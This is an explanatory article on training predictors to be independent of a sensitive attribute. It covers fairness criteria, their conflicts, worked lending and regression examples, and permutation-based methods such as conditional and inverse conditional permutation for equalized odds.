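# Training predictors to be independent of a sensitive attribute: permutation and adversarial methods and their cost in accuracy

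## What it means for a prediction to be independent of a sensitive attribute

Supervised learning is machine learning that builds a prediction rule from past cases with known outcomes. For example, a bank that wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan starts with each past borrower's features, such as income and credit history, and a record of whether they repaid. A learning algorithm searches for a function of the features that matches the repayment outcomes as closely as possible, and the bank applies that function to new applicants.

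This procedure does not control how predictions are distributed across groups of people. Researchers in algorithmic fairness have therefore proposed conditions that predictions should meet. Many of these require the prediction to be statistically independent of a sensitive attribute such as race, sex or age, often after conditioning on the true outcome. Several methods try to enforce this condition during training, usually reducing accuracy somewhat.

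Here, as in *FairICP* (Lai and Guan, 2024), X stands for the features, A for the sensitive attribute, Y for the true outcome, and Ŷ = f(X) for the prediction. Ŷ can be a yes-or-no decision, a number such as next year's medical costs, or a probability for each possible class. A can be a single characteristic or several taken together. The features may or may not include A; *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes* (Romano, Bates and Candès, 2020) allows both.

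### Three conditions

Two quantities are independent when learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. If Ŷ is independent of A, then a person who sees only the prediction learns nothing about the applicant's group. In symbols, Ŷ ⊥ A, which means that for every prediction ŷ and every group a,

P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = a) = P(Ŷ = ŷ).

Two quantities are conditionally independent given a third if they are independent within every group that shares a value of the third. For example, schoolchildren with larger shoe sizes tend to read better because they are older, but among children of the same age the link should mostly disappear. Neither independence nor conditional independence implies the other, since two quantities can be dependent overall but independent within every group, or dependent within groups in ways that cancel out overall.

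Demographic parity is the unconditional version, Ŷ ⊥ A. For a yes-or-no decision it means equal approval rates in all groups. Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, conditions on the true outcome:

Ŷ ⊥ A | Y.

When Y and Ŷ each take two values, equalized odds requires both the true positive rate (the share of repayers whom the bank approves) and the false positive rate (the share of non-repayers whom it approves) to be the same in every group. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. The definition of equalized odds also applies when Y is a number. A model that predicts medical use satisfies equalized odds if, among people with the same actual use, the predictions have the same distribution in every group.

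Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds because they saw two flaws in demographic parity. A bank could satisfy demographic parity by approving equal shares of two groups, even if it selected applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Demographic parity also rules out the perfect prediction Ŷ = Y whenever the groups repay at different rates, whereas equalized odds always allows it.

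Sufficiency swaps the roles of outcome and prediction, requiring Y ⊥ A | Ŷ. Among people with the same score, the repayment rate must be the same in every group. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) point out in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, that ordinary training often achieves sufficiency approximately, provided the model can detect group membership from its inputs. Imposing it would therefore change little in current practice, which helps explain why methods that alter training mostly aim at the other two conditions.

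### A worked example

Suppose a bank receives loan applications from two groups of 100 people each. 60 applicants in group 1 would repay, as would 30 in group 2. The bank approves 80% of repayers and 10% of non-repayers in both groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Would not repay | 40 | 70 |
| Repayers approved (80%) | 48 | 24 |
| Non-repayers approved (10%) | 4 | 7 |
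| Total approved | 52 | 31 |
| Share of approved who repay | 92% | 77% |
| Wrong decisions | 16 | 13 |

The rule satisfies equalized odds by construction. It fails demographic parity, since it approves 52 people in one group and 31 in the other. It also fails sufficiency, because approved applicants repay with probability 92% in group 1 and 77% in group 2. The last row shows that equalized odds does not guarantee equal overall error rates. The groups have matching error rates among repayers and among non-repayers, but their overall error rates are 16% and 13% because they contain different proportions of repayers.

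### Why the conditions conflict

If the groups repay at different rates, a rule that approves repayers at the same rate in every group, and does the same for non-repayers, must approve a larger share of the group with the higher repayment rate. This breaks demographic parity. It also breaks sufficiency, because that group has proportionally more repayers to begin with, so its members are more likely to repay than people in other groups who get the same decision.

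The arithmetic behind the clash with demographic parity is short. Write p for a group's base rate, the share of its members who would repay. Its approval rate is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Under equalized odds both groups share the same TPR and FPR, so

gap in approval rates = (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates.

In the table this gives 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, the difference between 52% and 31%. With unequal base rates, the gap closes only if TPR equals FPR. The bank then approves repayers and non-repayers at the same rate, so its decisions carry no information about repayment.

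Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, state the general result for two groups and a yes-or-no outcome. When base rates differ, a score that satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds has no predictive value, only a perfect score satisfies both equalized odds and sufficiency, and no score satisfies both demographic parity and sufficiency. Allowing small violations does not help much. For a yes-or-no decision, their bound limits TPR − FPR in either group to the gap in approval rates plus the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR, all divided by the gap in base rates. The rule in the table exactly reaches this limit (0.21 / 0.3 = 0.7).

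Barocas and colleagues note that a useful score can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds when Y takes more than two values, so the conflict between these criteria does not automatically carry over from binary outcomes to regression.

The conflict became a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label went with the same rate of reoffending in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings belong together. With PPV for the share of people labelled high risk who do reoffend, and FNR for the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk, every yes-or-no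 classifier obeys

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

In the Florida data that ProPublica released, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With these base rates, and with PPV and FNR equal across the two groups, the formula implies that the false positive rate for Black defendants is about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for probability scores and showed that it still applies when the conditions hold only approximately. A designer therefore has to choose a condition before training starts, though these results don't show which one is preferable.

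### Why leaving the attribute out is not enough

Deleting A from the features generally does not make a prediction independent of A, because other features carry the same information. Hardt and colleagues call these features redundant encodings, while lenders more often call them proxies. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, gives ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples from lending. Suppose that 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 live in the northern half of a city, and a model approves only the people who live there. The model approves 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 without using A. If address is unrelated to repayment within each group, the same gap appears among repayers, so the model also fails equalized odds.

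Features that each correlate only slightly with A can together predict it well. Barocas and colleagues give the example of predicting gender from the websites a person visits. In data with many features, a model that loses access to A can reconstruct it from the rest and compute nearly the same function as before. Deleting the strongest proxies can discard useful information, since a feature such as length of credit history can reveal age and still help to predict repayment.

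Romano and colleagues left race out of the features when they predicted medical use and violent crime rates. Their statistical test still tended to give small p-values for the ordinary models, which suggests that the predictions depended on race even given the true outcome.

### Changing the data, the training or the outputs

Since omission does not work, something has to remove the dependence actively, and there are three points at which to do it.

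Pre-processing changes the data, either by reweighting or resampling the training cases or by transforming X into a new set of features that is independent of A. If the transformation succeeds, any prediction computed from the new features alone is also independent of A. Sharma's proposal is a milder version that corrects each proxy feature instead of deleting it.

Post-processing leaves the model as it is and changes its outputs. The method of Hardt and colleagues uses a finished prediction and the applicant's group to make a new, partly random decision. Suppose a model approves 10% of non-repayers in both groups, but 80% of repayers in group 1 and 60% in group 2. The bank can lower the approval rate for group 1 repayers to 60% by keeping the model's decision for a random 71% of group 1 applicants, and rejecting 26% and approving 3% regardless of the model's decision. The false positive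 rate stays at 10%. For yes-or-no predictions, a small linear program finds the adjustment of this kind with the smallest expected loss. The approach works on any finished model, and Hardt and colleagues proved that applying it to the best possible score gives the best possible predictor under equalized odds. But it needs A for every new applicant, and it openly applies different rules to different groups, which many people object to.

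In-processing changes the training itself, as the permutation and adversarial methods do. Barocas and colleagues expect it to allow the highest accuracy, because the algorithm optimises the model under the independence condition. They also note that the developer needs the raw data and control of the training. The developer typically needs the sensitive attribute A for the training cases, but the finished model can make predictions for new applicants without it.

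### Prediction loss plus a penalty for dependence

A training algorithm minimises a prediction loss, which measures how far predictions are from outcomes. The natural choice for yes-or-no decisions is the misclassification rate, the share of predictions that are wrong. The bank in the table makes 29 wrong decisions on 200 applicants, a rate of 14.5%. A common choice for numerical outcomes is the mean squared error, the average of (Y − Ŷ)². The misclassification rate is awkward to minimise directly because it jumps as a model's parameters change. Classifiers are therefore usually trained on cross-entropy, a smooth loss that grows as the model assigns a lower probability to the class that occurred.

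In-processing methods mostly add a second term to this loss. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) gives the general form for demographic parity:

average prediction loss + λ × ψ(Ŷ, A),

where ψ measures the dependence between predictions and attribute, and λ ≥ 0 sets how much that dependence counts. At λ = 0 ordinary training returns. For equalized odds, ψ has to measure dependence given Y instead. Romano and colleagues use a weight between 0 and 1, here written μ:

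(1 − μ) × prediction loss + μ × dependence.

The two forms are equivalent for μ below 1, with λ = μ / (1 − μ). At μ = 1, the objective no longer includes accuracy, and a model that gives everyone the same prediction is optimal because a constant is independent of every variable.

The methods differ mainly in how they measure dependence. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) lists several measures, the simplest being the difference between the groups' average predictions. That difference can be zero while dependence remains. For example, if two groups have the same average score but one has a wider spread, a high approval threshold still admits more people from the group with the wider spread. Correlation can also be zero while dependence remains. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* uses distance covariance, which is zero only under full independence. Lai and Guan,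 like Romano and colleagues, derive the penalty from a second model trained to detect the dependence, and use artificial copies of A for comparison.

Suppose a model predicts repayment perfectly for the two groups of applicants, and approves 60 people in group 1 and 30 in group 2. Its loss is 0, and the gap in approval rates is 0.30. Equal approval rates would require at least 30 wrong decisions, for example rejecting 15 repayers in group 1 and approving 15 non-repayers in group 2, for a loss of 0.15. If the penalty is the approval gap, with weight μ, the perfect rule scores 0.30μ and the equal-rates rule scores 0.15(1 − μ), so training selects the perfect rule when μ is below one third and the equal-rates rule when μ is above it. If the penalty instead measures violations of equalized odds, the perfect rule scores 0 at any weight, and no accuracy is lost. Real models do not predict perfectly,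 and Barocas and colleagues show that even the most accurate score the features allow will generally violate equalized odds when base rates differ, so a developer should expect to lose some accuracy by enforcing equalized odds too.

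## Choosing the attributes, the condition and the price to accept

Before training starts, a developer has to decide whether to condition on the outcome, which sensitive attributes to protect, and whether the model may use them. These decisions affect how much the independence condition reduces accuracy, and in simple cases the developer can calculate the reduction in advance.

### Whether to condition on the recorded outcome

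Equalized odds compares people who have the same recorded outcome, Y. Tang and Zhang (2022) point out in *Attainability and Optimality* that this makes sense only if the record is unbiased. Records are often biased. A dataset on reoffending, for example, usually contains arrests, because nobody can record the crimes that the police miss.

Suppose two groups of 100 people each contain 40 who reoffend. The police arrest 30 of the 40 in group 1 and 20 of the 40 in group 2, and nobody else. A model that predicts every arrest correctly satisfies equalized odds, since Ŷ = Y. But it labels 75% of the reoffenders in group 1 as high risk and only 50% of those in group 2, so its predictions reproduce the difference in policing.

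A model that predicts reoffending perfectly labels 40 people in each group as high risk. Measured against arrests, its error rate is 15%. It has 10 false positives among the 70 people in group 1 without an arrest (14%), and 20 among the 80 in group 2 (25%). Because these rates differ, the model violates equalized odds, and a developer who enforced the condition would make its predictions of reoffending less accurate.

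That equalized odds always allows perfect predictions, which *FairBalance* (2021) lists as an advantage, becomes a weakness when the labels are biased.

Demographic parity does not condition on Y, so it is less affected by this problem. In the example, the model that identifies all reoffenders satisfies it and the model that predicts arrests does not. But this depends on the groups reoffending at the same rate, which the developer cannot determine from arrest data. Demographic parity also leaves the prediction loss unchanged, so training still compares Ŷ with the recorded Y. A developer who suspects biased labels should look for a better measure of the outcome first. Without one, part of any measured loss of accuracy may only reflect errors in the labels.

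Another option is counterfactual fairness. As Romano and colleagues describe it, predictions must stay the same after a hypothetical change to A and to everything A influences. Applying it requires a causal model of how A affects the other variables, which developers often lack.

### Which attributes to protect together

A prediction can be independent of race and of gender separately, yet depend on the two together. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an example with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. A classifier accepts all black men and all white women, and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of each gender and half of each race, so it satisfies demographic parity for each attribute alone, but the two attributes together determine the decision. If Y is a coin flip unrelated to race or gender, the classifier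 also satisfies equalized odds for each attribute alone.

Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party. In symbols, Ŷ ⊥ (A₁, A₂) | Y implies both Ŷ ⊥ A₁ | Y and Ŷ ⊥ A₂ | Y, but those two conditions together do not imply the first.

Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites experiments from 2019 in which common fairness methods, including adversarial ones, often satisfied a condition for each attribute separately but clearly violated it for combinations of attributes. Most methods were not designed for combinations. Lai and Guan developed FairICP because most algorithms for equalized odds can handle only one attribute.

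A developer can merge categorical attributes into a single attribute with one value for each combination. However, d yes-or-no attributes define 2^d groups, so ten attributes give 1,024 groups, many of which will contain few people or none. A numerical attribute such as age must first be divided into bands, unless the developer uses a method that handles numbers directly.

Kearns and colleagues instead protect every subgroup that can be described simply using the attributes, for example every subgroup defined by a cut-off on a weighted sum of them. They proved that even checking a finished model across all such subgroups is computationally hard in the worst case. In practice, ordinary learning algorithms can search for the worst-treated subgroup. They used such algorithms to train classifiers with approximately equal false positive rates across subgroups defined by 18 attributes.

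Only a perfect model could protect every conceivable subgroup, because the people a model misclassifies are themselves a subgroup with an error rate of 100%. The developer therefore has to choose the attributes and the family of subgroups before looking at the errors. Adding an attribute can only make the condition stricter, so it never raises the best accuracy a given type of model can reach.

### Whether the model may use the attribute

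The finished model does not need A as an input, but leaving it out can make predictions much less accurate. Romano and colleagues simulated two groups whose features X₁ and X₂ have the same distribution, so the features carry no information about A. In the majority group (90% of people), Y = 2X₁ + X₂ plus noise. In the minority group, Y = X₁ + 2X₂ plus noise. They trained neural networks on 500 cases, with and without a penalty for violating equalized odds, and measured the root mean squared error (RMSE) on 2,000 new cases.

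| Model | RMSE, majority | RMSE, minority | RMSE, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without A | 1.020 | 1.659 | 1.098 |
| Penalised, without A | 1.303 | 1.240 | 1.297 |
| Ordinary, with A | 1.007 | 1.175 | 1.025 |
| Penalised, with A | 1.061 | 1.053 | 1.061 |

(The two group headings are swapped in the original table.) With A as an input, the penalty raised the overall error by only 0.036, and the penalised model was still more accurate than the unpenalised model without A. Without A, the penalty raised the error by 0.199. A model without A has to use the same formula for both groups, and the only linear formulas that satisfy equalized odds here give X₁ and X₂ the same weight, which fits neither group well.

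The ordinary model that took A as an input still violated equalized odds, even though it could have learned the right formula for each group. This was probably because only about 50 of the 500 training cases came from the minority, so the model learned that group's formula less well.

The drawback of using A is that two applicants with identical features can get different predictions because of their group. Laws or company policies may forbid this.

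European law also restricts the use of A during training. The General Data Protection Regulation limits the processing of special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The provider must also control access to the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them after correcting the bias. These conditions suit methods that need A only during training better than models that take A as an input for every decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that deploy them, so a developer needs to check which version applies.

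### Calculating the price in a two-group example

Romano and colleagues' main simulated example is simple enough to work out by hand. In it, Z₁ and Z₂ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and ε is noise with the same distribution.

| | Majority (90%) | Minority (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Features (X₁, X₂) | (Z₁, 3Z₂) | (3Z₁, Z₂) |
| Outcome Y | 3X₂ + ε | 3X₁ + ε |

In each group, Y equals three times the feature that varies more, plus noise. Y therefore has the same distribution in both groups, so the conflicts caused by unequal base rates don't arise.

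Consider a linear model without access to A, Ŷ = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂. Its mean squared errors are

majority: b₁² + 9(3 − b₂)² + 1

minority: 9(3 − b₁)² + b₂² + 1.

Ordinary least squares minimises 0.9 times the majority's error plus 0.1 times the minority's. Setting the derivatives to zero gives b₁ = 1.5 and b₂ ≈ 2.96. The model is close to the ideal formula for the majority, (0, 3), and far from the ideal formula for the minority, (3, 0). Its RMSE is 1.81 for the majority and 5.48 for the minority.

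Among people with outcome y, the average prediction is (27/82)b₂y in the majority and (27/82)b₁y in the minority. Equalized odds requires these averages to be equal, so b₁ must equal b₂. The variances are then equal too, and because all the variables are normal, so are the full distributions. With a common coefficient b, the mean squared error in each group is b² + 9(3 − b)² + 1. Its minimum is 9.1, at b = 2.7, which gives an RMSE of 3.02.

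A model with access to A can use the ideal formula for each group. Its only error is the noise, so its RMSE is 1 in both groups. It satisfies equalized odds because the joint distribution of Ŷ and Y is the same in both groups. The table compares these calculations with the test results that Romano and colleagues reported.

| Model | RMSE, majority | RMSE, minority | RMSE, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
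| Least squares, calculated | 1.81 | 5.48 | 2.44 |
| Least squares, reported | 1.79 | 5.48 | 2.40 |
| Gap between coefficients halved, calculated | 2.38 | 4.04 | 2.59 |
| Equal coefficients, calculated | 3.02 | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| Linear model with penalty, reported | 3.41 | 3.31 | 3.40 |
| Three times the larger feature, calculated | 2.38 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| Linear model with access to A, calculated | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

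The p-value from the test of equalized odds rose from 0.001 for least squares to 0.476 with the penalty, so the test no longer detected a violation. An earlier version by Romano and colleagues, in which the other group is the majority, reports similar results, with an overall RMSE of 3.33 and a p-value of 0.452 after the penalty.

The least-squares results match the calculation closely, but the penalised model had a larger error than the condition requires. Its RMSE was 1.00 higher than that of least squares. The condition accounts for 0.58 of that rise, and the rest comes from the way the model was fitted. The penalty may have shrunk the coefficients too far, since equal coefficients of about 2.2 would also produce an RMSE of 3.40. A developer who knows only the measured difference cannot tell how much of it comes from the condition and how much from the fitting method.

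Partial enforcement adds relatively little error. The least-squares coefficients differ by 1.46. Halving this gap and choosing the best coefficients for the new one raises the overall mean squared error from 5.94 to 6.73, a quarter of the increase that full equality requires. It also reduces the minority's RMSE from 5.48 to 4.04. The added error grows with the square of the change in the gap, so the first steps towards equalized odds add less error than the last ones. A similar pattern holds for other smooth losses near their minimum, where small changes to the model have little effect on accuracy.

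The loss of accuracy also depends on the type of model. A rule that predicts three times whichever feature is larger in absolute value satisfies equalized odds, because it treats X₁ and X₂ alike and the two groups are mirror images of each other. Its RMSE is 2.38 in both groups, which is lower than the overall error of least squares without using A. The linear model therefore lost accuracy because equalized odds was combined with a model too simple for the data. Romano and colleagues similarly argue that flexible methods often offer many prediction rules of nearly equal accuracy, from which a developer can choose one that approximately satisfies equalized odds.

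### When equalized odds is achievable

A constant prediction always satisfies equalized odds, but in the example above, predicting 0 for everyone gives an RMSE of 9.06 in both groups. It is harder to determine whether a useful prediction can also satisfy the condition.

If the features X are related to A only through Y, so that X ⊥ A | Y, then any prediction computed from X satisfies equalized odds. *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness with Equalized Odds Constraint* (Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund, 2025) makes this assumption for a system that has access to neither A nor Y when it operates. The assumption is strong because it excludes features such as an address that reveals ethnicity even among people with the same outcome.

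Tang and Zhang studied what happens without it and found that the answer depends on whether the model is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same prediction, or randomised.

For regression, they start with linear relationships. Suppose X = A + noise and Y = X + noise, where A and both noise terms are independent normal variables with variance 1. Among people with the same Y, the average of X is (A + Y)/2, so those with higher A tend to have higher X. A linear prediction based on X alone therefore violates equalized odds. Subtracting A/2 from X removes the dependence, so a model with access to A can satisfy equalized odds. The best linear model that does so is 1.2(X − A/2), with a mean squared error of 1.2, compared with 1.0 for the ordinary prediction Ŷ = X.

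This solution relies on normal noise. Tang and Zhang proved that if either noise term is not normal, no linear model that uses X can satisfy equalized odds, even with access to A. Their proof assumes that A and Y are dependent, but they are independent in Romano and colleagues' example.

They show that, for any deterministic model, the feature values leading to each prediction must have the same total probability in every group, given Y. They consider this unlikely unless the model exactly fits the structure of the data. The condition may be less restrictive when there are many features, because a deterministic model can use an irrelevant numerical feature as a source of randomness.

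Tang and Zhang illustrate the difference more concretely with a numerical classification example, which has a single yes-or-no feature and can be recast as 100 loan applications.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers | 40 | 10 |
| Non-repayers | 20 | 30 |
| Repayers with the feature | 60% | 20% |
| Non-repayers with the feature | 40% | 70% |

Without a fairness condition, the most accurate rule approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 2, and gets 70 decisions right. Within each group, a deterministic rule can approve everyone, nobody, only those with the feature, or only those without it. The only deterministic rules that give both groups the same true and false positive rates are approving everyone and rejecting everyone, and each gets 50 decisions right.

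A randomised rule can do better. In group 1, the bank approves applicants with the feature, which gives a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%. In group 2, approving applicants without the feature would give rates of 80% and 30%. To match group 1, the bank applies this group 2 rule to a random 40% of the group, approves another 28% regardless of the feature, and rejects the remaining 32%. Both groups then have rates of 60% and 40%, and 60 decisions are right, the most that equalized odds allows here.

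Tang and Zhang proved that randomised predictions can satisfy equalized odds under mild assumptions, in both regression and binary classification. For regression, the theorem guarantees only that the prediction will depend on the inputs, not that it will be accurate. In one classification experiment, accuracy fell from 71% without a fairness condition to 55% for a deterministic classifier and 54% for a randomised one. The measured violation was much smaller for the randomised classifier, at 0.03 compared with 0.34 for the deterministic one.

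For regression, they gave a neural network a random number as an extra input and let training determine how to use it. Adding independent noise to a linear prediction did not help, because the original dependence remained. On simulated data, a statistical test almost always rejected equalized odds for the deterministic network but often did not reject it for the randomised one. The randomised network had this advantage only when the test set was not too large compared with the training set, which suggests that smaller violations remained.

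A drawback of randomisation is that two identical applicants can receive different decisions by chance. Tang and Zhang consider this a concern where the stakes for individuals are high. They also warn that users might turn the randomised predictions back into deterministic ones, which would generally violate equalized odds again.

### The objection that equalized odds destroys information

In the lending example, the bank ignores the feature for 60% of applicants in group 2. Compared with using the feature as well as possible in each group, this lowers the approval rate for group 2's repayers from 80% to 60% and raises the group's false positive rate from 30% to 40%. Group 1's rates stay the same. Making one group worse off without benefiting anyone else is hard to justify as fairness. The linear regression example is less extreme because the minority's error falls, but the majority's error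 and the overall error both rise.

Romano and colleagues acknowledge that exact equalized odds "may force us to intentionally destroy information". This happens only when prediction errors differ between groups.

They propose enforcing equalized odds only as far as the developer wants, and reporting with each prediction a range that contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time in every group, a property they call equalized coverage. For a regression model, the developer can measure each group's prediction errors on cases not used in training, and make the group's range wide enough to cover 90% of them. In the linear example, least squares would need a range of about ±3.0 for the majority and ±9.0 for the minority, while equal coefficients would need about ±5.0 for both. The ranges let users see that a model is less reliable for one group. The coverage guarantee holds even when equalized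 odds does not, provided that the cases are independent draws from the same population.

This only partly addresses the objection. The ranges show how much uncertainty remains, but they do not restore information that the penalty removed. They also require A for every new person, so a developer who is not allowed to use A at prediction time cannot calculate them. And a cautious lender might reject more people from the group with the wider range, so the groups would again be treated differently.

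## Making comparison copies of the sensitive attribute

It is hard to measure directly how much a prediction depends on A given Y, especially when A contains several attributes. Romano and colleagues instead create an artificial attribute, Ã, that satisfies equalized odds by construction, and measure how much the real triples (Ŷ, A, Y) differ in distribution from the artificial triples (Ŷ, Ã, Y). This works only if Ã has the right relationship to Y, and achieving that is most of the difficulty.

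### Why comparing distributions is enough

Suppose a developer draws Ã for each person from the distribution of A among people with the same Y, without looking at Ŷ. Formally, Ã = h(Y, ε) for some function h and random noise ε that is independent of everything else. The pair (Ã, Y) then has the same joint distribution as (A, Y). Ã is related to Ŷ only through Y, so Ŷ ⊥ Ã | Y.

Romano and colleagues proved that a fixed model satisfies equalized odds if and only if (Ŷ, A, Y) and (Ŷ, Ã, Y) have the same joint distribution. If the two distributions are the same, they have the same conditional independences. Since Ŷ ⊥ Ã | Y, it follows that Ŷ ⊥ A | Y.

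For the other direction, suppose that the model satisfies equalized odds and that all variables are discrete. Then

If the prediction Ŷ is independent of the sensitive attribute A given the true outcome Y, then P(Ŷ = ŷ, A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y) × P(A = a | Y = y) × P(Y = y).

Given Y, Ã has the same distribution as A, so the middle factor, P(A = a | Y = y), equals P(Ã = a | Y = y). Ŷ and Ã are also independent given Y, so the product equals P(Ŷ = ŷ, Ã = a, Y = y).

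For example, suppose 60 loan applicants in group 1 and 30 in group 2 would repay, and a model approves 80% of the repayers in group 1 and 60% of those in group 2. Two thirds of repayers belong to group 1, so the copy assigns each repayer to group 1 with probability 2/3, whether or not the model approved them.

| Repayers | Real groups | Copy (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, approved | 48 | 44 |
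| Group 1, rejected | 12 | 16 |
| Group 2, approved | 18 | 22 |
| Group 2, rejected | 12 | 8 |

With the copy, the approval rate is 73% in both groups. The differences between the columns reflect the violation of equalized odds, and training with a discriminator is meant to shrink them.

Shuffling A across the whole dataset would be simpler, but it would break the link between A and Y. Suppose that two groups of 100 applicants contain 60 and 30 repayers, and the model predicts repayment perfectly, which satisfies equalized odds. After a full shuffle, each group would contain about 45 repayers, so the real and artificial triples would differ and the developer would penalise the model even though it has not violated equalized odds. A full shuffle is the right comparison for demographic parity.

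### Conditional randomization

The most direct method is to estimate the distribution of A given Y and draw new values from it. Statisticians call this conditional randomization. Romano and colleagues built a method on it that Lai and Guan call Fair Dummies Learning (FDL).

When A takes the values 0 and 1, Romano and colleagues use Bayes' rule. Write w for the share of training cases with A = 1, and g₁(y) and g₀(y) for the probability of outcome y in the groups with A = 1 and A = 0. Then

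P(A = 1 | Y = y) = w g₁(y) / [w g₁(y) + (1 − w) g₀(y)].

For a numerical outcome, g₁ and g₀ are densities. Romano and colleagues use kernel density estimation to fit them, which smooths the observed outcomes in each group into a curve.

Bayes' rule works the same way for any two values of A. Suppose that 90% of people have A = 0 and 10% have A = 2, and that Y given A is normal with mean A and variance 1. A person with Y = 0.5 has A = 2 with probability 3.9%, and a person with Y = 1.5 has it with probability 23.2%. The developer makes the copy by drawing a value of A for each person, using the probabilities for that person's Y.

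The model of A given Y requires neither features nor predictions, so a developer can improve it with any extra records that contain only A and Y.

The method becomes less reliable as the number of attributes grows. With ten yes-or-no attributes, Bayes' rule requires an outcome distribution and a population share for each of the 1,024 groups, however small. With several numerical attributes, the developer has to estimate a joint density, which takes far more data than estimating the density of one attribute. Mixed types are also hard to model, since few standard models describe attributes such as sex, race and age jointly. Lai and Guan left FDL out of one experiment with these three attributes because they saw no straightforward way to estimate the attributes' distribution given Y.

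### Conditional permutation

A developer can make comparison copies by reordering the observed values of the sensitive attribute instead of inventing new ones. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) develops this method to test whether two variables are independent given a third.

Let π be an ordering that gives person i the attribute of person π(i), and let q(a | y) be the density of A given Y, or the probability if A is discrete. Conditional permutation (CP) selects π with probability proportional to

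q(A_π(1) | Y_1) × q(A_π(2) | Y_2) × … × q(A_π(n) | Y_n).

Dividing by the sum of this product over all n! orderings turns it into a probability.

To see why these weights are right, suppose an analyst knows everyone's Y and Ŷ and the list of attribute values, but not which value belongs to whom. If the model satisfies equalized odds, Ŷ adds no information about the attribute beyond what Y provides, and the probability that π is the true assignment is exactly the probability above. The copy is therefore another draw from the distribution that produced the true assignment. Berrett and colleagues proved that the original data and any number of such copies are then exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution.

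CP can also be described as conditional randomization restricted to draws that contain exactly the observed values of A, in any order. For two people from the numerical example, one with A = 0 and Y = 0.5 and the other with A = 2 and Y = 1.5, the table gives the probability of each possible copy.

| Copy (Ã₁, Ã₂) | Conditional randomization | Conditional permutation |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 73.8% | 0% |
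| (0, 2), as observed | 22.3% | 88.1% |
| (2, 0), swapped | 3.0% | 11.9% |
| (2, 2) | 0.9% | 0% |

Among the randomized copies that contain one 0 and one 2, 11.9% are swapped, the same share as under CP.

If the estimate of q is poor, conditional randomization can produce a copy with too many members of one group or with ages that nobody has. A discriminator could detect these errors even if the predictions were fair. CP avoids them because it keeps the observed values of A and their frequencies. It also preserves combinations of attributes, since each person's attributes move together. Berrett and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, an inaccurate estimate of q inflates the false alarm rate of their test no more than it does with conditional randomization.

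CP needs the distribution of A given Y, so it faces the same estimation problem as conditional randomization when there are many attributes. A poor estimate of this distribution can match attributes to the wrong outcomes.

### Inverse conditional permutation

Lai and Guan avoid this problem by swapping the roles of A and Y. Suppose three people receive new attributes in the order (A₂, A₃, A₁) and keep their outcomes, which gives the pairs (A₂, Y₁), (A₃, Y₂) and (A₁, Y₃). Keeping the attributes in place and reordering the outcomes as (Y₃, Y₁, Y₂) gives the same three pairs. In general, applying π to A gives the same set of pairs as applying its inverse, π⁻¹, to Y.

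A developer can therefore choose an ordering by asking how probable the rearranged outcomes are given the attributes. Inverse conditional permutation (ICP) selects π with probability proportional to

q(Y_π⁻¹(1) | A_1) × q(Y_π⁻¹(2) | A_2) × … × q(Y_π⁻¹(n) | A_n),

where q(y | a) is now the density or probability of Y given A.

With the true densities, ICP and CP assign the same probability as each other to any given ordering. By Bayes' rule, q(a | y) = q(y | a) q(a) / q(y). The products of q(a) and of q(y) over all n people are the same for every ordering, because reordering the attribute values does not change which values of a and y appear. Both products cancel when the weights are normalised, leaving only the product of q(y | a).

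This cancellation is the main benefit of permuting. Conditional randomization can also start from the distribution of Y given A, as Romano and colleagues do for a binary attribute, but it still requires the distribution of A to draw new values. ICP doesn't require that distribution, which is hard to estimate when A consists of several numerical attributes.

Y is usually a single variable, so estimating its distribution given A is an ordinary prediction problem with the attributes as inputs. This can require far fewer parameters than estimating the distribution of A given Y. If ten attributes and the outcome are jointly normal, describing A given Y takes 75 parameters (10 intercepts, 10 slopes, and 55 variances and covariances), while describing Y given A takes 12 (an intercept, 10 slopes, and a variance).

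### Drawing an ordering by pairwise swaps

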